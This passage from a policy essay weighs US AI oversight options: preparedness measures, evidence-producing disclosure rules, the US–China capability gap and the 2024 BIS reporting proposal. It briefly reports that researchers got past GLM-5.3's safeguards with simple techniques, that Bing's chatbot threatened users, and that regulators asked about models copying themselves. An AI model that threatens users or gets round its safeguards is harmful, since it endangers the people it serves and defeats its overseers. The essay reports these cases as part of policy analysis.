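When governments do write rules, Winter and Bullock want them to be easy to change. For example, a legislature could pass an "if-then" rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. It could also let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, while the legislature would have had to pass another bill.

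Their last recommendation is that Congress override state laws only after it has decided on a federal approach to the same subject, even if that approach is to have no rules. The ten-year moratorium that failed in 2025 would have overridden state laws before Congress had made that decision. According to Winter and Bullock, Congress had never done that with an emerging technology.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers, which a president might need in a real crisis but could also use to punish opponents. They think something like this happened in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company because of its position in a contract negotiation.

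Some of these measures go beyond preparation. An if-then rule is still a rule, and an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can impose duties on companies that had none before. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators with more capacity may use it too eagerly, and rely on Congress and the White House to restrain them. This safeguard will not reassure people who distrust the White House as much as they distrust the agencies.

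### If one of the assumptions is wrong

If transformative AI is many decades away, the case for almost unlimited spending fails. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that most of their measures would be redundant if progress levelled off. Some of the cheaper ones would still make sense, because today's models are good enough at finding software flaws to justify keeping a team of government testers.

If governments could confidently predict what harm AI would cause and knew how to prevent it, they should require the remedy rather than wait. This is roughly where Winter and Bullock disagree with people who want strict licensing now. Those people are often unsure about the details too, but they think they know enough about the danger to act.

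The argument doesn't require oversight to be inevitable. A government could prepare for a crisis it thought only fairly likely, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But the case for preparing weakens as the likelihood falls. If government may never need to regulate AI, the main effect of a well-staffed agency could be unnecessary regulation. People who distrust agencies tend to reject the assumption that oversight is inevitable, even if they expect AI to become very powerful.

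If a government could build a competent testing unit in a few weeks, it could wait for clear evidence of danger and build one then. Much of the urgency therefore depends on how long it takes to recruit experts, secure their facilities and give them legal authority.

Besides the four assumptions, the argument depends on preparation being a very small burden on developers. Someone could accept all four and still prefer to leave companies alone if reports and tests slowed them down badly. Winter and Bullock argue separately that the burden would be negligible.

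### Acting unprepared

The main criticism of a no-restriction posture assumes only that an AI emergency is reasonably likely and that the public would expect the government to respond. A government that had collected no information and hired no experts would still have to act, and it would probably act too late, use measures that were too blunt, or rely on what the companies told it.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used fictional scenarios to look for gaps in the American government's preparations. In one scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its research, which then progresses about ten times as fast. Some employees worry about national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously, so officials lose time they could have used to respond. Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people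 trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors inside the companies. They also wanted agencies to settle their responsibilities in advance and run drills. A government can't do much of this work once an emergency has started.

A scenario like this can reveal a gap, but it gives little evidence of how likely the emergency is. Still, parts of it have become less remote. In the story, the previous generation of models had made the company's research two to three times faster. By August 2026, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in its own research was just below two times.

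Officials who can't tell which models are dangerous might restrict all of them, or the wrong one. Winter and Bullock expect "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation" from a government that realises late how much AI is about to change. They discuss an extreme version from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He predicts that, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, the United States will stop private companies from building the most powerful AI and start an enormous government project instead. Someone who wants the state to stay out of AI should find that alarming, and so may have a reason to support a small testing unit now.

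An unprepared government might also depend on the companies for its facts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. This can happen without anyone lying, because officials who can't judge a technical claim may accept it from people who know far more than they do. Compulsory reporting alone could make the problem worse by giving an agency without experts even more company documents it couldn't assess.

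Governments that prepare can still fail. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain first and second for epidemic preparedness, and both then responded badly to Covid-19 in its first months. Plans and expertise improve a government's chances, but they are not much use if its leaders ignore them.

The criticism applies fully to someone who would close CAISI and refuse to collect information, but barely to Thierer or Londoño, who would both keep federal testers.

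### Reasons that don't depend on transformative AI

Some people reach a similar policy without assuming that transformative AI may be close. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three prominent academics and policy experts to help California find a better approach. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It describes human-level AI as an uncertain possibility, takes no position on when or whether anyone will build it, and doesn't endorse or oppose any bill.

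Bommasani and colleagues begin with what an international scientific report called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues propose policies that produce evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Officials would draw on the companies' expertise but make sure that outsiders could check the companies' claims.

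Supporters of this approach cite the history of tobacco and oil companies. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still emphasised doubt in public and successfully lobbied to limit the first compulsory warning, in 1966, to a single line on the packet. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming quite accurately while the company called such projections speculative. In both cases, compulsory disclosure and independent checks could have given the public better information much sooner.

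Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies don't necessarily have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. The cases also differ in what the companies knew. The tobacco and oil companies hid a harm they knew about, so disclosure would have revealed it, but AI developers are often unsure what their own evidence means, as Anthropic was when METR reviewed its research. The tobacco and oil cases therefore support disclosure more strongly than they support expecting it to settle what a government should do.

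They also tell the history of the internet differently from Thierer. The network's designers expected a small group of trusted users and paid little attention to security. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but the security weaknesses remained, and they became very hard to fix once millions of people depended on the network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments sometimes have only a short time to make a technology safer cheaply.

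This is a fair warning about early choices but a poor example of what happens when government leaves a private industry alone, because the Defense Department was building the network itself. The department could have demanded better security without passing any law, and even with that much control it did not get better security.

The California report's policies for producing evidence include published safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents, like the systems in aviation and medicine. Bommasani and colleagues also want legal protection for independent researchers who test models, because many companies' terms of service forbid such tests. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored, on average, 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. They think companies could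 disclose much more before having to sacrifice security or trade secrets, because so little information is public now.

Incident reports could also help a government that wanted no new AI rules, because existing regulators could use them to find harms they already have the power to address. Opponents of new rules rely heavily on existing law, which works better when someone has recorded what went wrong.

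Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, took a broader approach in November 2026 with two Princeton researchers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and explained the outlook behind it. It sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and by how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects on society. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people take the obstacles seriously but want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do.

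Medicine is their main example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They think people too often stop at that observation instead of asking how to make trials faster without making them less safe. A government would need people who understand both AI and medical regulation to answer that.

This outlook grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, world-changing technologies that the essay counts as "normal". Even so, the newer piece takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. It proposes measuring progress towards that, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. It objects that most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers, because AI has improved much faster at those than at open-ended work. In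 the first results from its own, more open-ended tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

That complaint applies to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which covers only well-specified tasks. Models could improve very quickly at such tasks and more slowly at deciding what research is worth doing. An official who didn't know the difference could think the figure shows far more or far less progress than it does.

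Kapoor and colleagues would probably spend the money differently from Winter and Bullock. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less hope in controlling access to them. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence. A government that followed their advice would need to know how quickly hospitals, courts and employers were adopting AI and what was going wrong there, which it couldn't learn from a few frontier developers. Whittlestone and Clark's plan had included pilot projects to gather this kind of information, tracking which industries were adopting AI and how it was changing people's jobs.

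### When more evidence means more delay

A government that decides to gather evidence first can keep gathering it indefinitely. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a reasonable demand for evidence can become a permanent excuse for doing nothing. They quote several such demands from the recent debates. Newsom, for example, wrote in his veto message that California's approach should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, wanted to keep existing regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

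Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it won't help. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some effects are also much harder to measure than others. For instance, subtle bias in the language a model uses about a group of people is harder to detect than a willingness to insult them. A disaster without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions had made engineers too confident before it exploded in 1986.

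Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the outcome. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues single out, Bommasani and sixteen others said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of the seventeen had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and the article did not list these ties. A note added later said that some authors had other affiliations, but not what these were.

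Casper and colleagues compare some demands for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation, and invite readers to guess whether particular quotations came from the AI debate or from those earlier ones. The comparison is effective, but a similar tone doesn't show similar motives. Honest people also ask for evidence, and sometimes they are right that a proposed rule would do harm. Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence alike.

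"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes that the first AI rules should be designed to produce evidence. A government might reasonably want strong proof before it bans a model, but it makes little sense to demand the same proof before requiring a company to disclose its test results, since those results may provide that proof. The paper lists fifteen goals for such rules and finds that the United States, the European Union, China and four other governments could all do considerably more to meet them.

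On this point they are closer to Bommasani than their criticism suggests. His 2024 article asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and the California report recommends several ways to make companies reveal more. Newsom's demand for evidence didn't delay legislation permanently. He vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, received the report in June 2025, and signed SB 53 that September. The new law was lighter than SB 1047, but it required companies to disclose information.

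The harder problem is deciding when there is enough evidence to justify stricter rules. A government could collect reports for years and always find a reason to wait for the next one. Winter and Bullock's if-then rules would partly solve this, because legislators would have to say in advance what finding would make them act. But they would also have to choose a finding that can be measured. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed over whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a law contained a threshold like that, the government would need its own experts to decide who was right.

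## Competition with rival states

Gathering evidence takes time, and many people in Washington doubt that the United States has any to spare. They fear that if American developers slow down, China will overtake them. The argument has five premises:

1. Being ahead in AI matters for national security.
2. Government oversight slows the leading country's developers.
3. It slows them enough for the rival to catch up.
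4. The rival's own government doesn't slow its developers as much.
5. Nothing the leading country gains from oversight makes up for the lost time.

The argument counts against a particular policy only if all five conditions hold for it. They could easily hold for a six-month ban on training but not for a quarterly report.

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance with it and the West would not. Vance and Thierer put more weight on the harm regulation does to developers. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, combined the two ideas at a hearing in May 2025, saying the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Hardly anyone estimates how much regulation would slow developers down, though the argument depends on it.

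Winter and Bullock agree that a lead matters, but they deny that the measures they recommend would shrink it much, and they think better security would help protect it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a reason to doubt the lead's value, since they expect AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adopt it than on who leads. Even the Trump administration's 2025 plan saw some benefit in testing, and wanted CAISI to examine Chinese models as well as American ones.

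### What a lead is good for

Chinese models are already good enough to worry American security experts. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems have formidable skills in coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks on their own. These companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards.

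An American lead therefore gives some warning before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. Early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026, let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete software exploits without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outsiders also found the model capable. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

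The defenders had roughly five months, and a government without its own testers would have spent part of that time deciding whether to believe Anthropic. So the more a lead over rivals matters, the more a country needs officials who know how to use it.

A country that is slow to use AI models also gains less from having better ones first. An army that takes two years to adopt new software gains little from having a better model six months before its rival does.

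Most governments have no lead in frontier AI to protect. Britain or Japan might worry instead that strict rules would make American companies release their models there late, or not at all. That is a reason to avoid burdensome rules, but it has little to do with competition with China.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

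To estimate how many months a Chinese model trails American ones, a tester scores it, finds an earlier American model that did about as well, and counts the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on which tests the tester chooses.

CAISI (2026) took a fairly careful approach when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. It borrowed a method from exam statistics that treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

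p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It chose the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

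On CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time. But the two models were much closer on some tests than on others:

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |
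| PortBench | Moving programs between programming languages | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |

CAISI used nine tests. V4 Pro was more than 30 percentage points behind on three of them and at most seven behind on the other six. DeepSeek's own report, which left out the three with large gaps, made V4 Pro look about as good as American models only two months old.

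CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival, so it matters that it committed to its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a similar pattern, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Public tests also become too easy, and when two models both score above 90%, the test reveals little about which is better.

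Later Chinese models came closer. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, comparable to an American one from the previous December, a gap of six months overall and four months on cyber security. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

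The same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had "reset the AI race overnight". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on 41 flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. American developers clearly still had a lead in July, though perhaps not in front-end coding.

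Estimates from late 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones still vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag by comparing GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. In December, Britain's AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's newest model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as an American model from June. AISI thought the gap had "broadly held" since July.

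Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated a smaller gap using an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A gap measured this way grows by one day each day until the next release, so two estimates made a few weeks apart can differ even if neither country has sped up or slowed down.

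A reasonable range for the American lead over China in late 2026 is two to seven months, with the larger gaps in cyber security. But all these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lead is longer if American developers keep much stronger models for their own use, and shorter if Chinese developers do. A government that wants to base its policy on the size of the lead would have to ask the companies about their private models.

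### What Chinese developers have to file

China regulates its own developers, and its rules for public chatbots are stricter than America's. Under the 2023 Interim Measures, companies whose services could sway public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filings cover the type of algorithm, how the service uses it, and the company's own risk assessment. Officials can also ask about the source and size of the training data and the rules workers followed when labelling it.

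A technical standard from 2024 sets out what the compulsory security assessment involves. Developers must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful. They need at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Much of this is about politics, and the standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values".

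The measures require companies to file with the regulator, but in practice companies wait for its approval before they open a chatbot to the public. This is de facto licensing, which Lyons and Londoño oppose in the United States. Approval can be slow. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until the end of August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services, including Zhipu's.

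Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in a 2023 paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, that the rules would change how Chinese companies build and deploy AI. Chinese developers therefore do face a comparable burden, though it is lighter for frontier research. The rules exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so a company can train its next model, and use it internally, while it waits for approval of the last one. The filings also focus on what a chatbot might tell people, and Beijing probably learns much less from them about whether a model can attack a computer network.

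Chinese models gained on American ones while these rules were in force. They might have gained faster without the rules, but a shortage of chips has probably held them back far more. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10% to China. American export controls are part of the reason, and they may well be slowing Chinese developers more than China's own rules are.

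The two governments could also agree to slow down together. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both had expressed concern about AI's risks. Neither could safely sign an agreement without experts to check whether the other was keeping to it.

### A six-month lead in numbers

How far oversight sets a country back against its rivals depends a great deal on what it delays. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and that developers in both countries finish a new generation of models every four months, each building on the one before. The table compares three policies that apply only to the American developers.

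| Illustrative policy | American lead after one generation | American lead after six generations |
|---|---|---|
| One-month review before each public release | 5 months in public models, 6 in training | 5 months in public models, 6 in training |
| One-month wait before each training run | 5 months | None |
| Reports that occupy 5 of a developer's 1,000 researchers | 6 months, less about 15 hours | 6 months, less about 4 days |

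While officials test a finished model before its release, researchers can use it themselves and start training the next one. The public gets every model a month late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next.

During the month's delay, the company still loses sales that would have helped pay for later training, and it learns nothing from users. Some foreign customers might choose a Chinese model instead of waiting.

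A wait before training is much worse for the leader, because it adds a month to every generation. American developers then need five months for work that takes their rivals four, so their lead shrinks by a month with each generation and disappears after six generations, or two and a half years.

The figures for reporting are based on the assumption that research output is proportional to the number of researchers, so losing five in a thousand slows the work by about 0.5%. The actual slowdown could be smaller, because a shortage of computing power often limits research more than a shortage of people does, and a company could hire other staff to write the reports. It could be larger if only the people running the training could answer the questions.

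Even if the actual delay were ten times as long, the developer would lose about five weeks over more than two years. The rival-state argument is strong against a rule that repeatedly delays training, and it has some force against a long review. Someone who uses it against reporting needs to explain how losing four days, or even five weeks, would let China make up six months.

### How small delays could grow

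One concern is that reporting may become more burdensome. An official who reads a worrying report may ask the company to hold off until it has answered some questions. A company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse, even if no law backs the request. Londoño similarly predicts that rules will tighten with each more powerful model, and the American government's treatment of new models in 2026 makes the concern harder to dismiss.

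Legislators can reduce this risk by stating that a company doesn't need to wait for a reply to its report. SB 53 works roughly this way, since developers send California summaries of their assessments without asking permission to continue. A statute can't prevent informal pressure, but an administration can also apply that pressure without collecting reports, and if it knows little about the models, it may target the wrong ones.

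Another explanation is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose it has doubled the American developers' pace while Chinese developers still work at the old one. If the Americans now stop training for a month, they lose as much progress as the Chinese make in two. They also get their next model later, which delays the research it would have helped with. A delay that looked trivial in 2023 could then be a serious setback.

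The same arithmetic can also favour the leader. If only the Americans have sped up, their lead grows by a month every month, so pausing is less risky for them. A pause would be dangerous when the rival is about to reach the same speed-up, and a government can't recognise that moment without good information about both countries.

Delaying a model's public release causes this kind of compounding only if the company must also stop using the model internally, so the compounding argument is strongest against reviews of internal models. Officials also know least about those models, so a government may have to choose between staying uninformed and imposing a delay that compounds. Reporting avoids this choice because a company can describe an internal model while continuing to use it.

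### Theft and distillation

A country can also lose its lead if a rival steals a model's weights, which would close a six-month gap at once, at least for that generation of models. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead in the illustration above, reports that took four days off the lead would be worthwhile if they helped officials cut the chance of a theft by a little over two percentage points, since 2.2% of six months is four days.

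How much reports would help depends on who reads them. Intelligence agencies often know more than companies about foreign hackers, but they need to know which systems to protect and how those systems work. Winter and Bullock's proposed security standards rely on the government having that expertise.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which doesn't require breaking into any systems. Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but American developers' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

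Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of two American models. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder saw some support for this in the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which were close to those of the best American models on ordinary work but far behind on cyberattacks. Copying could produce that pattern because American companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks, which leaves less cyberattack skill to copy.

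That is weak evidence, because Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills. GLM-5.3 also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it could build complete exploits only five months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. Z.ai might have learned from other American models or developed the skill itself. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

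If Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, they can follow closely but can't easily overtake. They would also get American models later if those models were released later, so a review before release would slow both sides. If Chinese developers could do as well without American outputs, a delay would set American developers back more, and stopping distillation would do little to protect their lead.

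Government could help settle the question. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, but an agency that received reports from all of them could spot one group using several services. CAISI could also look for signs of copying when it tests Chinese models. The antitrust guidance that Winter and Bullock want would let companies do some of this work together.

However, collecting information creates a new target for hackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. An office that held detailed accounts of every developer's training methods would be a similar target. It would be safer to ask for test results and reports of incidents and already fixed security weaknesses, and to leave the model weights and detailed training methods with the companies.

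## What reporting asks of developers, and the objections to it

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reports from every company that trained a frontier model. The public had a month to comment. BIS never finished the rule, but the proposal set out the thresholds, deadlines and expected cost, and the comments show fairly precisely what people dislike about reporting.

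### The 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required the Commerce Department to collect this information. BIS began in January 2024 by sending a compulsory survey to the companies it thought were building the largest models. The rule would have made the survey a regular requirement.

It covered any American company or resident who trained, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California later adopted. It also covered anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if very fast connections linked the machines. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold in under twelve days. BIS would therefore have known where large training runs could happen, even if the owner hadn't planned one.

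Each quarter, a company would email BIS a notice of its plans for the next six months. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, then 14 days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters.

The questions would cover current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft. They would also cover the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. BIS was interested in whether models could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves. BIS could also add other questions, so a company couldn't tell from the rule what it might be asked two years later.

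BIS justified the reporting rule on military grounds. Defence contractors were starting to build AI into their products, and the government wanted to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. The rule gave BIS no power to stop a training run or delay a release.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large, and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the government then abandoned the proposal.

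### Hours and emails

Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending BIS one email every few months. This fairly describes the notices, but it leaves out the answers to BIS's questions, which would have taken nearly all of the estimated 5,000 hours.

SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and got about 333 hours each. It said its members' experience suggested that quarterly reports would take considerably longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) heard the same from its members and explained that a company would need help from its lawyers and from the people who run its computing infrastructure, train and test its models, and forecast customers' demand for computing power. SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year.

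They are probably right that BIS's estimate was too low, but neither gave its own figure. If the true total were ten times the estimate and only five companies had to share it, each would spend 10,000 hours a year, or roughly the time of five full-time employees. The earlier illustration of the American lead assumes this burden, which slowed a developer with 1,000 researchers by about four days over two years. On BIS's own estimate, each of the five companies would need about half of one employee's time.

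How often developers should report is a harder question. Annual reports would save work, but they could easily miss a model that a company trained, used internally and replaced within the year. Reporting on a fixed schedule can be less disruptive than reporting whenever a model comes out. Arnold and Llerena (2026) cite METR's argument that a report tied to a release gives staff a reason to rush the assessment. In the same paper, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they suggest that a company could respond to an incident by sending a brief notice while it deals with the problem and a full report afterwards.

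SIIA also worried about start-ups, but the thresholds make that concern hard to justify, since a start-up that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations can probably afford to pay someone to write the reports. SIIA's warning that BIS might collect more information than it could use is stronger, because BIS has few experts.

### Computing power as the trigger

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* supported collecting information but objected to how BIS chose whom to ask. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, the center considered computing power a poor measure, but it wanted BIS to base its thresholds on what models can do and update them as the technology changed. It pointed out that draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, already took this approach.

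The criticism is fair, but BIS wanted notice of training runs up to six months in advance, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer does know roughly how much computing power it has set aside. A government could therefore use computing power to decide who must give advance notice, and test results to decide which finished models to ask more about.

A badly chosen threshold also does less damage in a reporting rule than in a licensing rule. If the rule covers a harmless model, the developer has to submit some paperwork, and if it misses a dangerous one, officials know as much about that model as they would with no rule.

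The center's other concern was open-source AI. Volunteers in several countries may build a model together without anyone clearly owning it, and a duty to track who possesses the weights could discourage them. But at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, someone has to pay for the computers, and that person or company can file the report. Once the weights are public, the filer can state that anyone may have them. The concern would become serious if BIS lowered the threshold far enough to reach volunteer projects.

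### A Korean War statute

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called this an abuse of emergency powers. It said AI was not an emergency and the government should seek companies' voluntary cooperation.

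Bullock (2024) replied in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that Congress had never limited section 705 to emergencies or military production. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include energy and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for civilian purposes. BIS had surveyed the AI industry under the Act once before, in 1994. Much of the detailed case for reporting, including Bullock's reply and Arnold and Llerena's article, comes from one think tank, the Institute for Law & AI.

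Bullock admitted the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, and a permanent reporting system would be new. He still expected a legal challenge to fail, and doubted anyone would bring one, because the leading developers didn't oppose compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports every six months and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

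No court ever considered the question. Bullock's reading of the statute looks sound, but even if it is, the foundation was right that a law from 1950 can't show that Congress wanted the executive branch to monitor AI companies indefinitely. Congress could settle that by passing a new law, which Bullock also wanted. A statute would have been more durable too, since a president could cancel the reporting programme by revoking a previous president's order.

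### Trade secrets

Reports like these would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. BIS promised to keep them confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. SIIA and the Chamber still wanted BIS to say clearly that nobody could obtain the reports through a freedom of information request.

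SIIA also objected to sending the information by email. If a company emails an encrypted file and then emails the password, anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. SIIA asked for an isolated system with strict limits on access. This is a good objection to the way BIS planned to collect the information, and BIS could have met it cheaply. OpenAI asked that BIS use the information only to make sure that AI stays available, safe and reliable. That request addresses a different worry, that another department might use a safety report against the company that submitted it.

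Companies have some reason to want more than a promise that their reports will stay confidential. California used to make charities give the state a confidential list of their major donors, and the attorney general's office accidentally made nearly 2,000 of these filings public online. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation challenged the requirement, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2021.

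### Compelled speech

That case was about donors' freedom of association. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and a developer could challenge a reporting law on that ground. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as the number of calories in a meal. They are more suspicious of laws that make a company give its opinion on something contested.

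In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state laws on these grounds. One would have required social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The other would have required online services to assess how their products might harm children. Those assessments were confidential, so a reporting law may be blocked even if it keeps the reports confidential.

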